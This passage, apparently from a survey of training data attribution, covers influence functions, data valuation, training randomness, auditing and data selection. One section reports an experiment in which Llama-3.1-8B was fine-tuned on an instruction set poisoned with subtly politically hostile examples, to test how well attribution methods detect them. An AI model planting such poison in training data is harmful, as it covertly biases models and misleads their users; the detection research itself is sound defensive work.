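Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether errors cancel out in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature or formed a cluster, some were random, and others contained the examples with the highest or lowest influence on a query. They summed the influence estimates in each group, retrained the model without that group, and compared the sum with the actual effect of removing it.

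The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The predictions were often far from the true values, and most were too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order. The correlation was lower, 0.77 to 0.86, for a dataset of sentence pairs in which each group came from one crowdworker.

The sums were too small because the influence formula asks what happens when one example leaves and all the others stay. If the data contain 50 near-copies of an example, removing one changes little, since the other 49 hold the model in place. Each copy gets a low score and the 50 scores have a low sum, but removing all 50 could change the model a great deal. For a group of identical copies, Koh and colleagues derived a correction:

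corrected effect = sum of influence estimates / (1 − c),

where c is the share of the loss's curvature in that direction that the group itself supplies. If the group supplies half of it, the effect is twice the sum, and if it supplies 90 per cent, ten times.

A correction that is about the same for every group doesn't change the ranking, but one that varies can. For example, a group with a sum of 1 and a share of 0.9 has an effect of 10, while a group with a sum of 2 and a share of 0.1 has an effect of only 2.2. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the correlation breaks down in this way, and other data in which the prediction and a more accurate approximation have opposite signs. Their theory allows much worse correlations than they found on real data, and they could not explain the difference.

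All their models were logistic regressions, for which the influence estimate of a single example is already accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether noisy scores average out. It shows that one systematic error, ignoring the joint effect of a group's members, can leave a ranking nearly intact. Whether this also holds for neural networks was an open question, and the first evidence was discouraging. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a term for the dependence between group members. It improved the estimates for linear models, especially for large groups, but in deep networks neither the plain sums nor the corrected ones were good estimates across different groups.

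### Redundant picks

Selecting the highest-scoring examples assumes that a set's value is the sum of its members' values. Dagli and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that both gradient-based and representation-based attribution rely on it. The assumption is least safe for the sets that selection produces, because examples that score high on the same queries tend to resemble one another.

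For example, in the one-parameter model from earlier, the parameter θ is 3 and the query is 5, so the loss is ½(3 − 5)² = 2. Suppose a pool contains several near-identical candidates that would each raise θ by 1. The loss has a slope of −2 at θ = 3, so the influence formula gives each candidate a predicted loss reduction of 2.

| Candidates added | Predicted reduction in loss | Actual reduction in loss |
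|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |

The third candidate makes the model worse, and the fourth removes the remaining gain. A ranking by individual score would put all four at the top.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the missing term. If δ is the total change that a set of new examples makes to the parameters, they estimate the change in the query's loss as

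∇L(query)ᵀ δ + ½ δᵀ H_q δ,

where H_q is the curvature of the query's loss. The first part is the usual sum of influence estimates. The second part splits into one term for every pair of examples. In the usual case where the query's loss curves upwards, a pair that pushes the parameters in the same direction incurs a penalty, and a pair that pushes in opposite directions earns a bonus. In the example above, k candidates give −2k + k²/2, which matches the actual reductions exactly because the loss is quadratic.

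Their algorithm selects data one example at a time and lowers each remaining candidate's score according to its overlap with those already chosen. For classifiers, they prove that two similar examples are redundant when their labels agree and complementary when their labels differ, because similar examples with different labels show where the boundary between classes lies.

They tested the estimates on deliberately similar groups, in six combinations of dataset and model. The rank correlation between plain sums and the results of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67. They also chose training images of handwritten digits from a pool of 5,000. When they chose only a small number, the images with the highest individual scores were mostly of a few of the ten digits, and a network trained on them did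 worse than one trained on randomly chosen images.

The same thing happened when Heo and colleagues selected fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. Performance across seven tasks averaged 57.3 with plain influence scores, 63.0 with random data and 66.9 with the interaction term. Redundancy can evidently outweigh the benefit of selecting by influence scores, and more accurate scores for single examples would not help. The linear datamodeling score is unlikely to reveal the problem, because it tests random subsets, which seldom contain many near-copies of the same example.

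### Biases that averaging leaves in place

An influence score is a product of gradients, so an example with a large gradient tends to get a large positive or negative score on every query. Gradient size depends on things other than usefulness. Short answers, for example, have larger gradients. *LESS* had to correct for this, and *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) adopts the same correction.

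By the end of training, the model fits most examples well and their gradients are small. According to *TAKE* (2026), a method for condensing text datasets, the gradients that remain large belong to noisy or difficult examples, so scores from a single late checkpoint also overrate these examples. A developer who ranks by such scores may collect mislabelled data. *TAKE* instead uses gradients from the whole course of training and rescales them at each checkpoint so that no single checkpoint dominates.

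The queries can also bias a ranking. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used *LESS* to score a pool of training data against seven tasks, with the same number of reference examples for each task. Scores for some tasks were much larger than for others across the whole pool. Because *LESS* ranks each candidate by its highest score on any task, the tasks with larger scores dominated the selection. The selection favored MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the most, although the pool consisted mostly of reasoning problems. This did not improve results on MMLU, which were often worse than with randomly selected data.

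To correct this, they first rescale the scores for each reference example by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They then repeatedly add the candidate that most helps the reference example the current selection serves worst. Rescaling removes differences in scale between reference examples but not a bias towards certain candidates, because a short candidate that scores too high for every reference example will still do so afterwards.

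### Combining scores from many queries

Many selection methods lose the benefit of averaging because they don't average an example's scores across queries. Suppose there are 100 queries, the noise is as large as at ρ = 0.3, and scores are measured in standard deviations of the true effect. A useless example's average score will typically be within about 0.3 of zero, but its best score will be around 8 by luck. An example that improves every query by 2 will have a best score of around 10, which is hard to tell from 8 because best scores vary by about 1.4 from example to example. Its average score of about 2 would stand out clearly.

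The mean can miss examples that help only a few queries. An example that improves one query by 10 and has no effect on the other 99 has an average effect of 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. Its highest score, however, will usually be large enough to give it a fair chance of being selected. The choice between the mean and the maximum therefore depends on whether the same data helps all the queries.

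In practice, errors in a ranking often do not cancel out. *DeGMatch* (2026), a method for choosing reasoning data, compares rules for shortlisting 30,000 candidates by their similarity to a set of reference problems. It measures similarity with text embeddings rather than influence scores, but the shortlisting rules are the same. Under a round-robin rule, in which the reference problems take turns to pick their closest remaining candidate, every problem kept at least 893 of its 1,000 nearest candidates. That minimum fell to 96 when candidates were ranked by their highest similarity to any reference problem, and to 40 when they were ranked by mean similarity. Ranking by the mean favoured problems that had many similar candidates.

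*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) also chose round-robin after pilot experiments, and found that averaging scores across tasks did worse. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which also uses embeddings, gives each document its best rank over thousands of benchmark questions. Both rules make sense if the aim is to cover many different needs, but they lose most of the protection against noise that averaging provides. *LESS* is a compromise, since it averages within each subtask and takes the best result across subtasks.

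Rules based on ranks or votes keep more of that protection. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that a few very large values can dominate an average of raw scores. They convert the scores from each query and each layer of the network into ranks and add up the ranks. A variant counts votes against the examples that each query and layer ranks lowest. Both rules often identified harmful training data better than averaging did. *ICONS* (2025), which selects data for models that handle images and text, reports that a majority vote across tasks beat the mean, the maximum, best rank and round-robin. A vote counts how many tasks favour an example and ignores how strongly, so one score that is high by chance cannot get the example selected.

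### Which valuation gives the steadiest ranking?

Changing the definition of an example's value can also reduce noise. The field of data valuation defines this value as the average change in a model's performance when the example is added to some subset of the other data. Definitions differ in how they weight these subsets. The leave-one-out effect uses only the subset containing all the other data. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every individual subset the same weight.

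Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, asked which definition best preserves a ranking when the performance figures are noisy, as they are whenever training involves chance. Their analysis uses a list of the model's performance on all 2ⁿ subsets of n examples, and considers pairs of examples that differ in value by at least τ on average at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the list, measured as a Euclidean distance, that could reverse the order of such a pair. It is τ for the leave-one-out effect and τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, and they prove that no other definition in this family has a larger one. With 20 examples, the margin is about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf.

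An adversary who wants to reverse a ranking will tamper with the subsets that carry the most weight, but the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. The total disturbance it is guaranteed to withstand grows exponentially with the number of examples n, but so does the number of figures that can contain noise. If each of the 2ⁿ figures contains independent noise of size σ, the total disturbance is about σ × 2^(n/2). The guarantee therefore covers noise of up to about τ/2 in each figure, however many examples there are.

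The practical difference was still large. Wang and Jia computed the values of CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in training randomness. The average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Banzhaf's advantage comes partly from how they estimate it. They train models on random subsets, and an example's value is the mean performance of the models that included it minus the mean performance of those that did not, so every model contributes to the estimate for every example.

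A ranking can be stable and still be wrong. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images mislabelled, flagging the tenth with the lowest Banzhaf values gave an F1 score of only 0.22, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. The F1 score combines the share of flags that were right with the share of bad labels found. Leave-one-out and Shapley did worse on these images, though Shapley clearly did best on several smaller datasets.

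The Banzhaf value is not always the steadiest either. The safety margin describes the worst case, and real training noise is not chosen to do the most damage. *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, by Li and Yu, studies a family of values in which each of the other examples joins the subset with probability w. The Banzhaf value has w = 0.5 and leave-one-out has w = 1. The paper proves that, under a simple model of the noise, the best w depends on the noise, and no single w was best in all of its experiments.

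Rankings also depend on the measure of performance. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, ranked the same data once by its effect on accuracy and once by its effect on the F1 score. On a credit dataset, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was −0.47 with Shapley values and 0.87 with Banzhaf values. Banzhaf was the most stable on seven of eight datasets. However, *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) finds that Banzhaf is about as unstable as Shapley under some other changes to the performance measure. But if a developer drops the lowest-valued 10 per cent of the data, the choice of measure affects whether an example is kept or dropped for only 2 to 5 per cent of examples. That is tolerable for selection, but less so for anyone who has to defend a verdict on one of those examples.

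The Banzhaf value is stable because it averages over models trained on random subsets, most of which contain about half of the data. This averaging does little harm to a developer, since the next model will train on different data anyway. But an auditor may want to know how a document affected one existing model trained on all of the data, and the Banzhaf value doesn't measure that.

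## Can the effect of one example on one model be known?

Training randomness is a bigger problem for auditing than for data selection. A developer selecting data has not yet fixed the next run's initial parameters and data order, so the most useful score predicts an example's average effect over possible runs. For an auditor, that average is only indirect evidence of the example's effect on one finished model, and it is weak evidence when training randomness changes the model's behaviour more than the example does.

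### Error that a better method cannot remove

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express this difference as a split of the prediction error. Let w describe the training data, with a weight of 1 for each example that stays in and 0 for each one that goes. Let f(w) be the model's output on the query after training on that data, and f̂(w) a method's prediction of it. Training twice on the same data gives two different values of f(w). Averaged over training randomness, the squared error is

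E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²].

The term (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² is the reducible error, and it is zero for a method that predicts the average output exactly. The remaining term is the variance of the output between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom call it irreducible because it does not depend on the prediction, so a better method cannot lower it.

For example, suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a certain document raises the average loss by 0.01. A perfect attribution method would predict this increase of 0.01. If an auditor checks the prediction by retraining once without the document, from a new initialisation, the measured change in loss will have a standard deviation of 0.14 across possible runs, so the loss will fall instead of rising 47 per cent of the time. If a developer removes 50 such documents and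 their effects add up, the average loss rises by 0.5, which is easy to detect above the same noise.

### Most single effects are smaller than the noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) made an early measurement of how often one image's effect could be distinguished from training randomness. They used very small datasets, one of 150 handwritten digits from three MNIST classes and one of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, so that they could retrain without each training image in turn. They trained a small convolutional network from ten random initialisations, with and without the image, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave them 50 models with the image and 50 without it. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference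 in loss at least as large as the one they saw. Researchers conventionally treat an effect as real when the p-value is below 0.05.

The p-value averaged over all pairs was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. These averages are only a rough measure of noise. A well-calibrated test gives an average of 0.5 on pure noise, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. The likely reason is that the runs with and without an image started from the same ten initialisations, but the test still counted differences between initialisations as noise. However, the test also treats all 2,500 comparisons between the two sets of 50 models as independent, which lowers the p-values. The MNIST average also varied widely with the size of the training set, from 0.714 with 90 images to 0.331 with 150.

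Still, the broad finding is believable, because removing one image out of 500 barely changes what a network learns, whereas a new initialisation can lead it to a different solution. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the initialisation and varied only the data order, the MNIST average fell to 0.025, which means that most training images had a consistent effect on most test images. Fixing the initialisation helped much less on CIFAR-10. Even with a fixed initialisation, a vision transformer averaged 0.786 on the 150 digits. They fine-tuned this larger kind of network with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. For a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits, a sample of 1,000 pairs averaged 0.761.

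Every experiment with convolutional networks found some pairs in which the training image changed the loss by much more than the run-to-run variation, but the experiments with the transformer found almost none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. However, finding them takes many retrainings, and the attribution methods did not pick out the same pairs as retraining did.

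A score can also be stable without being right. On the MNIST images, the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, while the true effects had an average of 0.331, so the scores hardly changed from run to run although the effects did. If an auditor checked such scores by recomputing them on a second model, the two sets would agree, but their agreement would have little to do with the true effects.

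When Nguyen and colleagues used scores to look for mislabelled images, the share they found depended heavily on which training run the scores came from. Developers can reduce this variation by averaging scores from several runs, since they need the average effect to choose data for the next run anyway.

### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Training randomness also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate by how much. In the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the output of each retrained model is the average output for its subset plus noise. Let λ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the average output across subsets. Retraining R times on each subset and taking the mean divides the noise variance by R. The noise is unrelated to the predictions,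 so it leaves their covariance with the outputs alone, but it multiplies the variance of the outputs by 1 + λ/R. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so

measured correlation = correlation with the average output / √(1 + λ/R).

Vary and colleagues estimated λ in three settings by retraining on each of 300 or 400 subsets 20 to 40 times. From their values one can work out what a perfect predictor of the average would score on a typical query:

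| Model and data | λ | One retraining | Five | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT on QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The Spearman correlations are slightly lower than these ordinary correlations, at 0.46 for CIFAR-10 with one retraining and 0.75 with five. The CIFAR-10 networks started from random parameters and the two language models from pretrained ones, which probably explains much of the difference in λ.

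A method that scores 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with five retrainings has a higher correlation, about 0.52, with the average output, which is what a developer selecting data cares about. Vary and colleagues show how to make this correction with as few as two retrainings per subset. The correction doesn't help someone who wants to know about one particular CIFAR-10 network, because the score for a single run cannot exceed 0.48, however well the method predicts the average.

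The effect of a single image is much harder to detect, because the subsets in this test each leave out 25,000 images. If the effects of images add up, the variance across random halves of a dataset of n images is about n/4 times the mean squared effect of one image. With 50,000 images and λ = 3.43, the noise in one run is then about 207 times as large as a typical image's effect. Reducing the noise in the comparison to the size of that effect would take about 86,000 runs with the image and 86,000 without it. An image with 50 times the typical effect would need only about 34 runs on each side. The few pairs that stood out in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues presumably involve unusually large effects like this.

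### Replaying the run

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initialisation, the data order and every other random choice in training, so that the same data always produce the same model. The irreducible error, which comes from training randomness, is then zero, and there is an exact answer to how the model would have differed without a given document. They call the task of predicting that answer single-model attribution.

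Their method, MAGIC, is an exact form of unrolled differentiation. It starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step, it loads the training state and the batch of examples used there. It calculates how much each example's weight affected the output through that step, and then how the output depends on the state just before. An example's score is the sum of its effects over all the steps, which is the derivative of the output with respect to its weight. Earlier methods only approximated this derivative. The remaining error comes from using the derivative to make a straight-line approximation.

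Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting a random 1 per cent of the training data, retraining with the same randomness and comparing the result with the prediction. The Spearman correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap arises because a method that predicts the average outcome across runs cannot capture what is peculiar to one run. MAGIC's predictions also nearly matched the true losses in size, whereas those of the other methods were of the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC becomes less accurate as deletions grow from 1 to 20 per cent of the data, because it approximates a curve with a straight line and the two move further apart as more data is removed.

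The computation required grows with the number of queries, because each query needs its own pass back through training. In practice, each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10 that is about 15 minutes on one GPU. This is much faster for a single query than the older methods, but most of the computation in those methods can be shared across many queries. For a large pretraining run, explaining one output would take several times as much computation as the run itself. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is an attempt to recover the derivatives for many queries at once.

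MAGIC also has requirements that an auditor may not be able to meet. Somebody must have kept the initial parameters, the data order and the exact training code, so in practice the developer has to cooperate. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. If doubling a tiny change in weight does not roughly double its effect, no method that adds up scores can predict the outcome. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom deal with this by changing the recipe, or by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, though the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. A developer can plan for this before training, which an auditor of a finished model cannot do.

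*MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested this kind of attribution while a model acquired new capabilities, and found that the attribution's validity depends on the training recipe. Over a full run, the quantity the method carries backwards grew too large for the computer to represent. The retraining checks therefore started from a checkpoint partway through training and kept the data in the same order.

Even an exact answer about one run may not apply to other runs. A document could have made this model worse but improve most models trained on the same data. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging single-model predictions over many seeds gives the average effect, but that the effect on one model can't be recovered from the average.

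### Predicting the spread of outcomes

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) keep the randomness of training and try to predict how an example changes the distribution of outputs. Training many times on the same data gives one distribution, and training many times without the example gives another. The example's influence is a measure of the difference between them, such as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

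The choice of measure can change which example ranks as most influential. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most. Removing a different point changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more across the retrained models, an effect that a score based on averages would have missed.

To make such predictions without retraining for every example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on all the data, estimate how removing the example would shift each model's parameters, and compare the models' outputs with and without that shift. They can estimate the shift with unrolled differentiation or, with less computation, the influence function. They prove that the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function's estimate when training lasts long enough, the learning rate shrinks in the right way and the model settles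 in a local minimum. The proof excludes directions in which the loss is flat, but it doesn't require the loss to be convex, so it justifies using the influence function in deep networks better than the original derivation did. But large language models generally stop training well before they settle in a minimum, and the experiments used small networks on MNIST and a table of concrete strengths.

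On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", as Mlodozeniec and colleagues put it. Basu and colleagues found low correlations with retraining, but the method may have predicted the distribution of retrained models well, with the actual retrained model being one random draw from it. This is a fair defence of the method, but an auditor still has to explain one particular model.

The distribution of outcomes across training runs is sometimes enough to attribute a fault in one model to one document. Suppose that 10 per cent of runs produce the fault when the document is in the data, and 1 per cent do when it is not. If each run with the document is paired with a run that has the same initialisation and data order but lacks it, the fault must appear only with the document in at least 9 of every 100 pairs. So at least nine in ten of the faulty models would have been sound without the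 document, and an auditor could name it as the cause with some confidence without replaying any training run. If the document raises the rate only from 9.9 to 10 per cent, the same reasoning guarantees only that at least one in a hundred faulty models would have been sound without it. The distribution can therefore identify a strong cause but rarely a weak one, and the auditor has to know both rates quite precisely.

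### Influence as a hypothesis test

When outcomes vary between training runs, it can be unclear which of two examples matters more. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two examples both lower a model's accuracy. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the other raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. Someone who will train once should probably remove the example with the certain effect, while someone who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the other.

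Panda and colleagues define influence by how well an observer could tell, from the outcome of training, whether the example was in the data. The observer can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference, and being stricter about one means making more of the other. Training consists of a great many similar steps, and a relative of the central limit theorem implies that the trade-off between the two errors approaches a standard form. It is the same as for telling apart two normal distributions that have a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, then

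μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Every example gets one number, so a ranking is possible again. At μ = 0, the outcome gives nothing away. An observer who accepts 5 per cent false alarms will detect the difference 26 per cent of the time at μ = 1 and 91 per cent of the time at μ = 3. Privacy researchers use the same kind of test to find out whether a model was trained on somebody's data.

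Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The f-INE algorithm instead uses the checkpoints of a single run. At each checkpoint, it computes the similarity between the query's gradient and the average gradient of a random batch that includes the example, then does the same for a batch without it. It subtracts the corresponding values for an auxiliary model to remove trends that all runs share. The algorithm then tries every threshold for separating the two resulting sets of values and keeps the largest μ.

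To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues poisoned the instruction-tuning dataset LIMA with 50 instructions whose answers were subtly hostile to Joe Biden and 50 similar ones about abortion, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it. The top 20 per cent of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the Biden examples, compared with 44 per cent for *LESS*. The f-INE scores also varied much less across three training runs. One poisoned example was a gentle story about Biden's childhood with a few sour remarks. *LESS* missed it because the story's average similarity to the query was ordinary, while f-INE detected it from a few checkpoints where the similarity was unusual.

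This is useful for cleaning data, but it is weak evidence about any one example. LIMA has about 1,000 clean examples, so the top fifth of the list holds more than 200 examples, and only about one in seven of them was Biden poison. The experiment shows that f-INE ranks known poison highly, but Panda and colleagues did not retrain without individual examples to check whether μ measures their effect. The algorithm measures variation between checkpoints of one run, which may differ from variation between independent runs. It also keeps the largest μ, which favours examples that have a few extreme values by chance. On mislabelled MNIST digits, where simpler methods already work, f-INE was only 0.05 per cent better than TracIn.

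The computation the method needs grows with the amount of data and the number of checkpoints, as it does for *LESS*. But Panda and colleagues used 100 saved checkpoints, and the method needs the auxiliary model as well as gradients at each checkpoint. An outside auditor with access only to the finished model could not use it.

### What a high LDS does not show

MAGIC's 0.96 is an LDS, and each test deleted 500 random images at once. If the effects of individual images add up and there is no training noise, the ordinary correlation across random subsets equals that between individual scores and individual effects. A high LDS is therefore good evidence about the scores taken together, but one wrong score hardly changes it, so it doesn't show that any particular score is accurate.

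Take 50,000 examples with a typical effect of 1, positive or negative, and suppose that every score is perfect except one.

| The one wrong score | Correlation across random subsets |
|---|---|
| True effect 10, score 0 | 0.999 |
| True effect 0, score 10 | 0.999 |
| True effect 0, score 300 | 0.60 |

If the other effects follow a normal distribution, the largest is a little over 4. A harmless document with a score of 10 would therefore top the auditor's list, yet the LDS would fall by only 0.001. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* warns that a single outlier can ruin an LDS. The last row confirms this, but only for an enormous outlier.

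Effects that are not additive cause a different problem. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out that different relationships between data and behaviour can produce the same individual scores. For example, two documents can get the same scores whether a model needs to read both of them to show a behaviour or only one.

| Documents in the training data | Both needed | Either enough |
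|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No |
| One of them | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

A model may need both of two documents to show a behaviour, or either one may be enough. If random subsets include each document half the time, the best-fitting additive scores are ½ for each document in both cases, and their correlation with the behaviour is 0.82. But an auditor who asks what would have happened without one of the documents should get opposite answers in the two cases, because removing one eliminates the behaviour if the model needs both and changes nothing if either is enough.

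Tests that delete only 1 per cent of the data come closer to the auditor's question, because nearly every subset still contains both documents. A score computed at the full dataset, as MAGIC's is, can also distinguish the two cases. But when either document alone is enough to teach the behaviour, both would score near zero, and a list of the highest scores would omit the only two documents that taught it.

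How often this happens in practice is unclear. Heidari and colleagues designed a task with strong interactions, in which a small transformer had to combine three relations, some of which it could learn from several interchangeable sources. Even when fitted to results from 1,024 retrained models, additive scores explained only 33 per cent of the variation in performance, while a model that allowed for interactions explained 93 per cent. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on facts about sport and music. There, additive scores explained 58 per cent of the variation, and a single model that allowed for interactions explained 67 per cent.

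An auditor who wants to attribute a model's behaviour to one document can test that claim directly by retraining the model without the document, using the same initialisation and data order. This takes one run per document, whatever the LDS. It is often feasible for a fine-tuned model. For a large pretrained model, it would take less compute to resume from a checkpoint saved just before the model first saw the document, if the developer kept one.

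## Do more accurate scores select better data?

One way to test whether data selection tolerates errors in scores is to select data once with rough scores and once with more accurate ones, then train a model on each selection. If the two models perform similarly, rough scores may be good enough, or scores of either kind may barely help. The test also needs a model trained on randomly chosen data to help tell these cases apart. The table gives invented benchmark results for three possible outcomes.

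| Outcome | Random data | Rough scores | More accurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection works despite error | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Selection gains from less error | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Selection gains little from attribution | 60 | 60.5 | 61 |

Imperfect scores can still select better data than random choice does, and more accurate scores can improve the selection further. For example, if scores and true effects are jointly normal, raising the correlation between them from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the benefit over random choice.

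### How LESS, DsDm and MATES choose data

Three methods from 2024 use rough scores to select training data. *LESS* ranks fine-tuning examples by the angle between their gradients and those of a reference set, and ignores how large each example's effect is.

DsDm, by Logan Engstrom, Axel Feldmann and Aleksander Mądry, selects pretraining data with datamodels. A datamodel predicts the loss on a reference example by adding up one weight for each training example (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025, *Small-to-Large Generalization*). Because the prediction is a sum, the set of k examples with the lowest predicted loss is the k with the most favourable average weights. DsDm estimates those weights with TRAK, using a smaller model than the one that will be trained on the selected data.

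According to Deng and colleagues, MATES (by Zichun Yu, Spandan Das and Chenyan Xiong) probes the model during pretraining to measure the effects of some candidates, then trains a small second model to predict such effects. This avoids the gradient formula and its straight-line approximation, but the second model makes errors of its own.

### Choosing batches during training

Deng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that accuracy matters. Besides deriving the more accurate influence formula for AdamW, they used it to choose data while a model was training. At each step t they drew a batch of candidates at random, scored them, trained on the best and discarded the rest. A candidate z had the score

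∇L(reference, θₜ)ᵀ δ(z, K),

where δ(z, K) is the estimated change in the parameters, K steps after this update, from leaving z out of it. A positive score means that leaving z out would raise the loss on the reference set, so z is worth keeping.

With K = 0, the score covers only the update. A larger K also includes how the next K steps change z's contribution, but the straight-line approximation adds error at each of those steps. Offline selection has the longest horizon. The developer trains once on all the data, scores every example over the rest of that run, and retrains from scratch on the best examples.

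They tried this look-ahead rule in four settings:

| Model and training data | Reference data | Kept at each step | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron on MNIST | Held-out digits | 32 of 64 | 10 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST | Held-out digits | 32 of 64 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu3 (instructions) | 16 questions from TyDiQA | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on 40% of Alpaca (instructions) | 16 dialogues to summarise | 6 of 8 | 2 |

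In all four, scores from the AdamW formula selected better data than scores from the SGD formula. The Tulu3 experiments also varied the share of data kept and the fine-tuning method. The table shows perplexity on the TyDiQA test questions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning and share kept | SGD formula, during training | AdamW formula, during training | AdamW formula, offline |
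|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, 50% | 2.029 | 1.886 | 1.957 |
| All parameters, 80% | 2.055 | 1.933 | 1.939 |
| LoRA, 50% | 1.810 | 1.764 | 1.868 |
| LoRA, 80% | 1.872 | 1.859 | 1.872 |

The better formula lowered perplexity by 7 per cent in the top row but by less than 1 per cent in the bottom row, where the difference is within the spread between runs.

These results are evidence that accuracy matters when a developer selects data. The SGD formula ignores how AdamW rescales each parameter's update, for every candidate at every step, so much of its error is probably systematic and would not average out over more examples. But Deng and colleagues did not compare either formula with random selection, so the SGD scores may already have captured most of the available benefit, or almost none of it. The experiments therefore show that reducing the error improves selection, but not whether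 selection fails with the SGD formula.

The best K also depended on the learning rate. For the perceptron, Deng and colleagues tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25. The lowest test error came with K = 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², K = 10 at 10⁻³ and K = 25 at 10⁻⁴. In their explanation, looking further ahead reveals more about a candidate's effect but adds approximation error, and smaller steps let the approximation hold for longer.

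This is plausible, but a falling learning rate could favour a larger K even if the scores were perfect. When each step changes the model less, a candidate's effects take more steps to appear. The largest K tested performed best at the lowest learning rate, so the optimum there may be even larger.

Selection during training matched or beat offline selection in all four settings, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the error that builds up over a long horizon. Offline scores would have another disadvantage even if they were perfectly accurate. They measure the effect each example had in a finished run on all the data, while scores computed during training measure the effect it would have on the current model, which is more useful for selection.

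In 2025 Engstrom and others proposed choosing data with much more accurate scores. Their method, metagradient descent, uses exact derivatives like those in MAGIC. The developer trains on an initial set, computes these derivatives for the reference loss, raises the weights of helpful examples, lowers the others and trains again. Even if this selects better data than *LESS* does, accuracy may not be the reason. Each round recomputes the scores for the set chosen so far, so a near-copy of an example the model has already learned from would score low. Scores computed only once would not reflect this, however accurate they were.

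### Scores from smaller models

Developers often compute scores on a small proxy model and use them to choose data for a large one. If selection tolerates error, the proxy can be very small.

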